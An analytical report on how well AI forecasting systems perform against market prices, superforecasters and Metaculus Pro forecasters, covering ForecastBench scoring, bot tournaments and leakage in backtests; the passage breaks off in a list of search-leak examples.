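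Epoch AI looked for breaks in trends in public data and found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark, but that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That is too little to establish the old trend confidently, so the analysis could easily miss a real break.

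### Has anyone predicted a break in time?

Extrapolation misses breaks in a trend, but a forecaster with good judgment might see one coming, for example because companies have found a better training method or AI has begun to do much of the research. If she also gets the timing right, she could beat every curve fitted to past data. Few forecasters have shown that they can predict the timing.

Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. He had thought this might produce an 8-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon that month was about 2.3 hours. Progress had been somewhat faster than before, but there was no big jump. The horizon did pass 8 hours six months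 later, so the arguments may have been wrong about the date but not the direction.

In a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, the median of 8 experts gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, and the median of 10 superforecasters gave 8%. METR's later finding at Anthropic does not show which group was closer, because the survey asked about a larger acceleration, sustained for two years and measured in effective compute, the extra computing power that older methods would need to match a newer model.

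The AI 2027 scenario made a bolder prediction, that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025, they concluded overall that progress had been slower than in the scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points, while the scenario missed by 10.5.

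Their grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from their original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error. The published curve is the fairer test because readers had no other forecast to rely on. Choosing between trajectories afterwards gives a forecaster the same advantage that a critic gets from choosing between baselines.

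The scenario may have been closer on the speed of AI research. It predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would make progress in AI software 1.9 times as fast. Early that year, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought progress was behind the scenario's schedule, but in November METR arrived at the same number for Anthropic. The match is partly a coincidence, because METR measured overall improvement on benchmarks and attributed only part of the acceleration to AI. Still, the scenario predicted that AI would cause a speed-up at about this time, which makes it the best candidate so far for a break in trend that someone predicted.

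Its prediction for time horizons looks less likely to come true. The central trajectory reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. To get there from the 26.7 hours that Naam cites for September, the horizon would have to double every 56 days, which is faster than any of METR's fitted trends.

One correct call would not prove much, because false alarms count too. If breaks happen in one year out of five, someone who gives a 60% chance of a break every year has an expected Brier score of 0.32, twice as bad as the 0.16 from always saying 20%.

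## Do AI forecasters add anything to the market price?

Most AI forecasters are less accurate than the market price, and combining their forecasts with the price would barely improve its accuracy. The most likely exceptions are systems that research each question before they answer. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, whose scores are hard to interpret without knowing which market price it uses and when it takes that price.

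### How ForecastBench uses market prices

ForecastBench issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates by filling in templates from public data on subjects such as share prices, inflation and armed conflict. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. Each dataset question asks for up to eight forecasts, for dates between a week and ten years ahead.

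The other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Some of these sites have no trading, but ForecastBench treats their crowd forecasts as prices. Forecasters give a single probability for each market question.

The software finalizes the list of questions ten days before forecasts are due and records every market price that day. AI teams get the questions 24 hours before the deadline. The prompt for the main leaderboard, called the tournament board, includes the recorded price. A separate baseline board tests models without the price or any tools.

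To score market questions on the tournament board, ForecastBench uses a newer price, from the day the forecasts were due:

Adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the due-date price

A lower adjusted score is better, and zero means the forecaster was exactly as accurate as the due-date price. Suppose that price is 20% and a forecaster says 30%. If the event happens, her squared error is 0.49 and the market's is 0.64, so her adjusted score is −0.15. If it doesn't happen, her adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. Subtracting the market's error also adjusts for the question's difficulty. Dataset questions have no price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from how well all the forecasters did on them.

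ForecastBench then converts the result to an index on which higher is better:

Index = (1 − √(C + adjusted score)) × 100

Here C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, chose this scale so that perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. An index of 70 doesn't mean a forecaster was right 70% of the time. Someone who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but scores only 51.

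Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was strictly proper, but withdrew the claim after two readers pointed out that it isn't. On a single question, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect 58 points if she says so and 70 points if she says 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues showed that with ten independent questions the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears. The index doesn't change the ranking, because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores first and then rescales the average.

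The overall index gives equal weight to the set of market questions and the set of dataset questions. The superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as each dataset question.

ForecastBench originally scored unresolved market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast. Nobody can beat the market under that rule, because it treats the market's latest forecast as the truth. A test of whether forecasters add anything to the price has to use only resolved questions.

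### Who beats the price?

The most detailed test of this kind is an analysis of 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, which a user called Dominus posted on a forum in August 2026. Its main result is that 442 of the 527 forecasters who answered at least 50 of these questions did worse than the market, and none beat it after correction for the number of tests.

Two came close: the superforecasters' median forecast and a system from Cassi AI that searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

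| Forecaster | Adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi (version of May 2026) | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

On their 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market. Their skill relative to the price is 1 − 0.0830/0.1003, or about 17%. Dividing the ends of the interval by the market's score gives a range of about 2% to 35%, so the true figure could be negligible or very large.

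*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts from the same superforecaster survey with market prices on 76 questions. The forecasts scored 0.074 and the market prices about 0.096, a skill of 23% (p = 0.07). Because the forecasts are the same, this is more a check on the arithmetic than a second piece of evidence.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been ForecastBench's human benchmark since 2024, but much less convincing for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, singled Cassi out because it topped the leaderboard, which used mostly the same questions. The top-ranked of several hundred forecasters will usually look good on the data used to rank them.

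The post also misdescribes its main result. It says the 442 did worse than the price they were given, but the adjusted score compares them with the due-date price, which none of them was given. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the due-date price had a Brier score of 0.0767, and the older price in the prompt had 0.0843. An AI system that copied the price in its prompt would therefore look 0.0076 worse than the market and could end up among the 442.

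Otherwise, the post's account of the scoring matches the institute's documents. Bastani and colleagues describe the same difficulty adjustment and ten-day delay, and putting the superforecasters' −0.0173 into the index formula gives the published figure of 75.6. But Karger and colleagues filled in missing market forecasts with the crowd's forecast, while Dominus reports that ForecastBench uses 50%. The rule may have changed since 2024, but this doesn't affect the count of 442 because the analysis leaves out filled-in forecasts.

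Few forecasters beat the market, partly because half of the questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. If a price of 3% is right, its expected Brier score is 0.029, so even perfect foresight would improve on it by only that much on average. A forecaster who says 20% would do worse than the market by about the same amount. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%.

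That pattern could distort comparisons between people and AI systems, because they answered different questions. But when Dominus allowed for the mix of prices, the superforecasters' adjusted score changed only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

### What would a copier score?

A forecaster who submitted the market price in the prompt unchanged, on a representative set of questions, would have had an index of 70.93 in August 2026. This is a more useful baseline than 50 because a system can reach it without doing any forecasting. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than this. The other 69 did, though some of them were probably lucky. Cassi scored 5.67 points above the baseline, and the superforecasters scored 4.67 above it.

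The institute also runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. Including the price improved the index by a median of 15.66 points and helped in 29 of 30 runs. Typical scores were 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Even with the price, the models would have scored higher on average by submitting it unchanged.

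The index also moves when nobody's forecasts do. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and their adjusted score has stayed at about −0.0173, but their index fell by almost 5 points between April and August 2026:

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market's average Brier score (C) | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Index of the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
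| Superforecasters' lead over the price | 4.0 | 3.3 |

In those months, questions more often resolved to outcomes that the market had priced as unlikely, which raised C. A higher C lowers every forecaster's index. It also shrinks the gaps between forecasters, because the square root is flatter at higher values.

The drift can mislead people who convert the index back into Brier scores. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* made this conversion in April 2026, when the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8. These correspond to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI's error was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With the August value of C and the same forecasts, the gap would have been about 33%. The difference of 0.02 doesn't depend on the question pool. The April figures also put the best AI system slightly below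 the due-date price.

### Can a forecast that loses to the price still improve it?

An encompassing test measures whether adding a forecast to the market price improves accuracy, even if the forecast is less accurate than the price. None of these comparisons measures that. Vaticinus Research applied an encompassing test to 342 configurations of leading AI models over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, from July 2024 to May 2026. After a correction for bias, adding a model's forecast to the market price improved the average logarithmic score by about 0.001, equivalent to raising the probability assigned to the actual outcome from 80% to 80.1%.

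Newer models added no more than older ones, even though the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and its successors. The 23 superforecasters who had answered enough market questions added about 0.09, equivalent to going from 80% to 87.5%. That figure comes from a single round, so its exact size is doubtful, but it shows that the test can detect a contribution.

Most of these models answered from a simple prompt, sometimes with a few news articles. Systems from outside teams, which do their own research, seemed to add slightly more to the market price. Vaticinus Research considers this result fragile and offers it only as a hypothesis.

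### Are the models copying?

Some AI forecasters almost certainly just copy the market price when they are shown it. When GPT-4.5 had market prices in its prompt, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. It submitted exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median gap between its forecast and the price was half a percentage point. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the model was simply copying.

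The correlation alone would be poor evidence that a forecaster had seen the prices. Suppose half the prices are 2% and half are 98%, and a forecaster who has never seen them answers 10% to the first group and 90% to the second. Her forecasts have a correlation of exactly 1 with the prices, even though none of them equals the price. Any competent forecaster will have a high correlation with the price when most questions are near-certain, because both depend on the same facts. Exact matches are harder to explain this way, particularly when the price is in the middle of the range.

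A forecast's similarity to the market price also doesn't show how the forecast was made. In Dominus's data, 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the due-date price. One anonymous entry among the leaderboard's top 30 was within half a point of a market price on 67% of questions. The entry might have reused the price in the prompt, looked up the current one, or reached a similar figure from the news. Outsiders can't tell which, because the teams don't publish their prompts.

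A much better test is to remove the price and see whether the forecasts get worse. The institute did this in paired runs, which show that its own models depend heavily on the price. No such test exists for outside entries, including Cassi. The superforecasters also had the price for all 90 of their market questions, and some of them mentioned it when they explained their forecasts.

### The Federal Reserve test

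In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared how well an AI system, market prices and superforecasters had predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The available account is a summary by Good Judgment, an interested party. According to that summary, the AI system was as accurate as the market but no better, and the newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet tell when the market was wrong.

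Before two of the decisions, the system explained that it relied on market prices from Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that calculates the odds of a rate change from futures prices. A system that starts from the market's odds and adjusts them slightly will almost automatically score about the same as the market, so the tie is weak evidence that the system can forecast interest rates.

Superforecasters have apparently done better. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier *Financial Times* analysis in which they were 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024–2025. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes another in which they also beat the markets in 2023. The Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so even three years of results are a small sample.

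Good Judgment's main example is September 2025, when superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was for a time below 90%. The Federal Reserve cut rates, but a forecast of 92% has a Brier score of only 0.0064 when the event happens, so the superforecasters gained very little by being certain. This one success also doesn't show whether certainty was justified. If the true chance was 92%, a forecast of 100% would have had a worse expected score than a forecast of 92% (0.080 against 0.074).

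### The AIA Forecaster

The strongest published evidence that an AI system can add information to market prices comes from AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater. Its AIA Forecaster runs ten AI agents on each question. Each agent searches the news independently, uses what it finds to choose its next search, and gives a probability. A supervisor agent then looks for points where the ten disagree and runs more searches to settle them.

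A final step multiplies the log-odds of the forecast by √3, because the models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. This turns 70% into 81% and 30% into 19%.

Alur and colleagues first tested the system on 76 market questions from ForecastBench's July 2024 round. They varied whether it could search and whether its prompt included the market price:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
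| Model with price | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search | 0.085 |
| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

Without search, the model's forecasts were less accurate than the market price it was given, as were those of the institute's own models. With search, its forecasts were more accurate than the price, even when it wasn't shown the price. The forecasts in the last row have a skill of about 22% relative to the price.

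Some of that advantage probably comes from newer information. The price in the prompt was about ten days old, while the system could search for news up to the day forecasts were due. Across ForecastBench, the market's own Brier score improves by 0.0076 with ten more days, about a third of the gap between 0.096 and 0.075. The proportion could be quite different on these 76 questions.

The second, harder test used 322 questions on politics, economics and technology from a prediction market, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded. The system forecast each question on five dates, making 1,610 forecasts in total. It did worse than the market, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.111, a skill of −14%.

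Combining the market price with the AIA Forecaster's forecast was more accurate than using the price alone. The best mix gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the forecaster 0.33, so a price of 40% and a forecast of 70% would become about 50%. Its Brier score was 0.106, about 4% better than the market's. To calculate this score, Alur and colleagues left out each forecast in turn and fitted the weights to the rest, so the improvement isn't just a result of fitting the weights to the answers.

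The 95% interval for the system's weight was 0.12 to 0.47, which suggests that it did contribute something. There are three reasons to be cautious:

- Five forecasts on one question share an outcome. If the calculation treated all 1,610 as separate questions, the interval is too narrow.
- The system's forecasts have already had their log-odds stretched, so they could earn a positive weight just by correcting overly cautious prices.
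- All the questions had resolved before the test, so later news could have reached the system through its searches.

Live questions remove the last problem. For a week in August 2025, the AIA Forecaster forecast open markets without access to their prices. On the 64 markets that had closed by August 26, its Brier score was 0.100, against 0.111 for the market, but with so few questions the difference could easily be chance. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI has caught up with superforecasters, makes the same criticism, though it considers this the most careful of the studies that make the claim.

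Alur and colleagues also scored 1,750 forecasts on open markets by comparing them with the current price. Search reduced the mean squared difference between forecast and price from 0.091 to 0.052. This is evidence that search helps, but this method, like ForecastBench's original rule for unresolved questions, can't show that a forecaster knows more than the market.

### Live markets in 2026

By mid-2026, some companies claimed to be making money from AI forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recounts meeting one founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Another founder said his company was beating the stock market by 25% and doing about as well on Kalshi and Polymarket, and Alexander believes both of them.

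Trading profits are in some ways a better test than a leaderboard, because the trader has to beat the current price and pay fees. They are also compatible with the ForecastBench results, because a leaderboard entry has to forecast every question, while a trader can choose to bet only where she thinks the price is wrong. Suppose a system copies the market price on 90 questions and, on another 10, correctly gives a 70% chance to events priced at 50%. Buying those 10 contracts has an expected return of 40% before fees. But the system's average Brier score over all 100 questions improves by only 0.004, which is far too little to detect with a sample of that size.

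But these claims come from the companies themselves, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it at conferences. Turning $35 into $2 million in seven months means multiplying the money almost fivefold every month. That normally requires risking a large share of it again and again, so for every such success, many other traders may have done the same and lost everything. Profits can also come from reacting to news a few seconds before other traders, which takes speed more than judgment. A convincing test would require publishing every forecast, along with the market price at that moment, before the outcome was known.

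The most recent large live test doesn't fill this gap because it compares bots with people rather than market prices. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the best bots finished only 0.26 points per question behind Metaculus's Pro forecasters.

### Where there is no market

A system that only matches the market price is no use to someone who can look up the price, but it could be valuable on questions that nobody trades. Alexander points out that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of questions, mostly ones of general interest. On other questions, a system's value depends on how accurate it is without a price to work from.

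A forecaster that copies the market price is worthless when there is no price to copy, and the institute's own models, which score 51.5 without the price, are nearly worthless too. The AIA Forecaster is much more promising. It roughly matched the market on the 64 live questions, even though its prompt didn't include the price and the testers had blocked the main prediction-market websites.

Blocking those sites doesn't remove all information about market prices, since news articles often quote betting odds. Questions that attract traders also tend to attract journalists, so an AI system has more to find. Accuracy on Polymarket questions is therefore a poor guide to how well the system would answer a question that may have no market price or news coverage, such as whether a company's small supplier will deliver on time.

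## Have AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters?

Teams of the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as teams of the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months. The top individual humans still outscore the top individual bots, and there is little evidence that AI systems are ahead overall. Most of the data comes from Metaculus's bot tournaments and ForecastBench, which use very different human benchmarks.

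### What a human benchmark can show

Strong human forecasters are a useful benchmark because they can give sensible answers even to questions with no market price or clear base rate. They are also the people a bot would replace. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so a bot that only matches them could still be very useful.

A bot can match the best human forecasters without beating a simple rule. Suppose 20 of 100 questions resolve Yes, and a bot and a human both answer 50% every time. They tie, but always answering 20% would beat both by 19 points per question on Metaculus's scale. That is about as large as the biggest lead Metaculus's human team has had over the bots.

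### Metaculus's bot tournaments

Metaculus has compared a team of bots with a team of Pro forecasters in six seasons since the third quarter of 2024. In spring 2026, Metaculus opened a new question to the bots every two hours, day and night, and closed it 90 minutes later. Slightly more than half the questions were yes-or-no, and the rest asked for a number or a choice among several options.

Ten Pros answered a random sample of these questions, 99 of which counted. The Pros had three days to answer, and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period. The bots therefore had more recent news than any Pro who answered early and didn't return to the question. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

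Metaculus chose the bot team by ranking 173 entrants on the 198 questions that the Pros didn't answer and taking the top ten. The match used different questions, so lucky guesses during selection didn't count towards the team's score. Metaculus has used this method since early 2025, when Wilson and Bash simplified an earlier one.

A team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. On multiple-choice questions, Metaculus takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. On numerical questions, it averages the members' probability distributions. It then compares the two teams:

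Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave it 72% and the Pros gave it 80%, the score is −10.5. A negative average means the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Head-to-head score | 95% interval | Bots' probability as a share of the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
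| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 99.7% |

The last column converts each average score into a typical ratio. In Q2 2025, for example, the bots typically gave the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the Pros did. The summer interval is estimated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.

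The first four seasons showed no clear trend, according to Metaculus, and a constant gap of about 15 points would fit all of them. The improvement of 19 points by spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so luck is very unlikely to explain it. The further gain of one point by summer could easily be luck (p = 0.784), and the summer interval is consistent with a modest lead for either the AI systems or the human forecasters.

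Much of the gain must come from better bots. One of Metaculus's own entries, which used OpenAI's o3 model with a simple prompt, finished second out of 96 entries in Q2 2025. In spring 2026, o3 with almost the same prompt finished outside the top 20 in a field of 173. o3's ageing training data may explain some of that fall, but most is probably due to stronger rivals.

Easier questions could also have contributed. When an outcome is nearly certain, every competent forecaster gives it a probability close to 100%, so their scores differ little. The widths of the intervals suggest that the standard deviation of the teams' head-to-head scores on single questions fell from about 42 points in Q2 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026. Either the bots had learned to forecast more like the Pros, or the questions left less room for disagreement.

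An entrant that followed a fixed rule would help separate these explanations, because it would gain on the Pros mainly if the questions had become easier. Metaculus doesn't appear to have entered a no-change or base-rate forecaster in any season, so its results don't show how much better either team would do than such a rule.

Averages also don't show how often each team won. In spring the Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The averages were close because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins.

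A more cautious team can produce this pattern. If the Pros forecast 95% and the bots 90%, the bots lose 5 points when the event happens and gain 69 when it doesn't. On average, the bots gain points if more than about 7% of such events don't happen. Metaculus doesn't report whether the bots were more cautious.

The bots did best on numerical questions, where they scored 3.47, compared with −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple choice. There were only 27 numerical questions, so this could be luck. The interface may also have helped, because bots can upload an exact distribution while humans have to draw theirs on a screen. When the answer is a count, some bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which raises their score without improving the forecast. Metaculus changes the question format when it notices this.

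### The status-quo prompt

Metaculus's own bots all use essentially the same prompt, which favours the status quo, but differ in their model or search tool. For yes-or-no questions, the prompt tells the model to write down, before it gives a probability:

- how much time is left
- what the outcome would be if nothing changed
- a scenario that leads to No
- a scenario that leads to Yes

These bots are the closest thing in the tournaments to a no-change baseline, but how far they depart from the status quo still depends on the model. The prompt can't explain the differences between the bots. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and one that reasoned for longer, and the second scored better every time. GPT-5.1's average score against Metaculus's other bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3 with longer reasoning.

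One of these simple bots made the top six in each of the first four seasons. In spring 2026 the best of them came 18th, because outside entrants had become better at building software that guides a model through its research. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good software of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

### Individuals and large teams

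Pros did better in the individual rankings than in the team match. In spring they took nine of the top ten places, and only two bots finished above the lowest-ranked Pro. Wilson reports that in summer Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

These rankings use total points, which penalizes missed questions. In spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average score than six of the ten Pros but finished 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 11 to 35.

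The team scores are probably closer because combining forecasts helps the bots more than the Pros. The Pros had already read one another's forecasts, so taking their median may add little. Bots built by different people are more likely to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

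Adding more bots made the team less accurate. In spring, accuracy began to fall once the team had more than ten members and levelled off at around 50 members. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, no better than the top-ten team scored in its first season. A median gives every member the same influence, so the team's forecast is mediocre when most of its members are.

### The 2026 Metaculus Cups

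Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with far more human entrants. De Neufville, who works with the company Preseen, reports that its bot came third in the spring 2026 Cup. By August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, and a bot called laertes led with 661 points to the best human's 621. De Neufville cautions that these tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

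One reason for caution is that a high rank in a Cup depends heavily on answering most of the questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, a simple bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But only 54 people had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, and 32 of them finished above the bot. Bots can keep forecasting without losing interest or taking breaks, which gives them an advantage unrelated to judgment. The fall Cup runs until January 1, 2027, according to Metaculus (2026).

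In November 2026, Alexander claimed that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on ordinary questions, citing the Cup and ForecastBench. The team results fit "equal" well, but there is much weaker support for "beat", since the bot team has not yet finished ahead of the Pros in any season. Alexander also thinks general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems.

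### The parity claim on ForecastBench

Alur and colleagues had already claimed in November 2025 that the AIA Forecaster was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on ForecastBench. Its Brier score was 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters, but this was a backtest.

The announcement from the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026 is stronger evidence because the AI systems made their forecasts before the outcomes were known. It gives one-sided p-values for four systems, each testing whether the system was as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast:

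| System | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI, first entry | 0.16 |
| xAI, second entry | 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

If Cassi's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, it would trail them by at least this much 41% of the time by chance. The other three p-values are low enough that a real deficit is quite plausible, and even a large p-value doesn't prove equal accuracy. The superforecasters still ranked first overall that month.

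Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events. Language models have an advantage on dataset questions because they can look up a lot of data and work out base rates quickly.

AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard by July. Entries typically appear there about ten days after submission, so the early scores come from the shortest-range forecasts. If the AI systems' advantage is that they find base rates quickly, a rule that uses those base rates directly might also do well. The announcement doesn't compare the AI systems with such a rule.

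Cassi did less well in the spring Metaculus tournament. Its bot came 14th in the individual ranking, behind all ten Pros, though it trailed the lowest-ranked Pro by only about one point per question.

The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It adds that the scores may change as more questions resolve and that many of the 95% intervals overlap substantially. It concludes that the results are more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than with AI systems beating them.

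### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI systems have even matched the best human forecasters. Its objections don't depend on that commercial interest, and the institute concedes the most important one in its caveats.

One objection to comparing AI systems with superforecasters is that the human benchmark has not been updated since July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch adds that today's models answer completely different questions from the ones the superforecasters had. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty, partly by comparing each forecaster with the market price at the time.

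This could favour either side. Top human forecasters now use AI for research, so a 2026 panel might be more accurate than the 2024 one, and the old scores would then make AI systems look too good. But Alexander says prediction markets have grown into a multi-billion-dollar industry. If that growth has made prices more accurate, today's AI systems are being measured against a harder benchmark than the superforecasters were, and the adjustment would make the humans look too good.

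Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It cites randomized trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals. However, the benchmark is the median of the superforecasters' forecasts, so it already has some advantages of a group. A reader of Bastani and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single language model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model.

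Metaculus's tournaments partly address the objection about teamwork, because the Pros worked together and the bot team still nearly matched them in both 2026 seasons. But the tournaments don't test how well anyone updates a forecast over several months, and Good Judgment considers such updating essential to its method.

Good Judgment's third objection is to **the choice of questions**. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment says these are really dataset questions, because sports databases and climate records can settle them. It says its own clients ask about new geopolitical situations and problems with little data.

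Elections are settled by official counts and can still be hard to forecast, so how a question is settled is a poor guide to its difficulty. But both examples have plenty of past data, and AI systems may do worse without it. They may also do worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these.

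Good Judgment's own evidence that humans are ahead is weak. It says language models haven't matched superforecasters in its client work, but it describes that sample as small and gives no scores. It also wrote in July that Metaculus's Pros had won every season by a large margin. In September, Wilson reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) that the Pros' lead in the spring was 1.25 points.

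The institute's main response is to collect new forecasts. In July it promised a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, along with updated dataset questions and a new type of question that forecasters answer with a range of values. No results had appeared by early December.

Good Judgment expects that the results of another one-off round would also become outdated. It wants a continuing contest in which forecasters update their answers, decision-makers nominate the questions, and anyone can see the forecasts. Metaculus already collects new Pro forecasts each season, but it writes short-term questions and keeps the Pros' answers private until the tournament ends.

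## Why can a test on past events show skill that is not there?

A backtest asks a forecaster about events whose outcomes the testers already know. Developers rely on backtests because live questions take weeks or months to resolve, and by then they may have a newer model to test. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) adds that live tests held at different times use different questions, which makes it hard to compare systems across tests. But a backtest is trustworthy only if there is no leakage, meaning that nothing from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster or shapes the questions. Leakage is hard to prevent, and it has made AI forecasters look much better than they were.

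A leak improves the AI system's score but not the baseline's. A constant forecast doesn't use articles, and a market price recorded in March can't reflect what happened in April. Suppose a model and the base rate would both score 0.20 in an honest test, so the model's skill is zero. If leaks give the model the answers to a quarter of the questions, its score falls to 0.15 and its measured skill rises to 0.25, although it forecasts no better than before.

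### Outcomes in the training data

A language model learns from text collected up to a cutoff date, and that text may describe the outcome of any earlier event. Testers therefore choose questions that resolved after the cutoff the developer reports. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that these dates are unreliable, because developers publish them to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to support forecasting tests.

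Paleka and colleagues give the example of a version of GPT-4o with a reported cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly gave the date as November 15. This doesn't prove that the model had seen data from after October, because the press had already discussed a possible November meeting that month. Using only events from after the model's release is safer, but it leaves few questions for testing the newest models.

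Prompting a model to ignore part of its training data doesn't work well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, instructed nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models scored better on events from before their cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap overall and 33% on politics and geopolitics.

The later questions might have been harder, so a second comparison tested two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, scoring 0.23 against 0.21.

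Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the leak. In 98.8% of cases, the reasoning of models trained to reason at length contained no mention of anything from after the stated date. Yet the gap between their scores on earlier and later events was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for other models.

### Search results and edited articles

Most forecasting systems search the web, so testers restrict the search to pages dated before the forecast. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how well this works on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. Despite the date filter, at least one result directly revealed the answer to 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. The leaks took several forms:

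- A database of missile launches, first published in 2017, had entries up to 2023.
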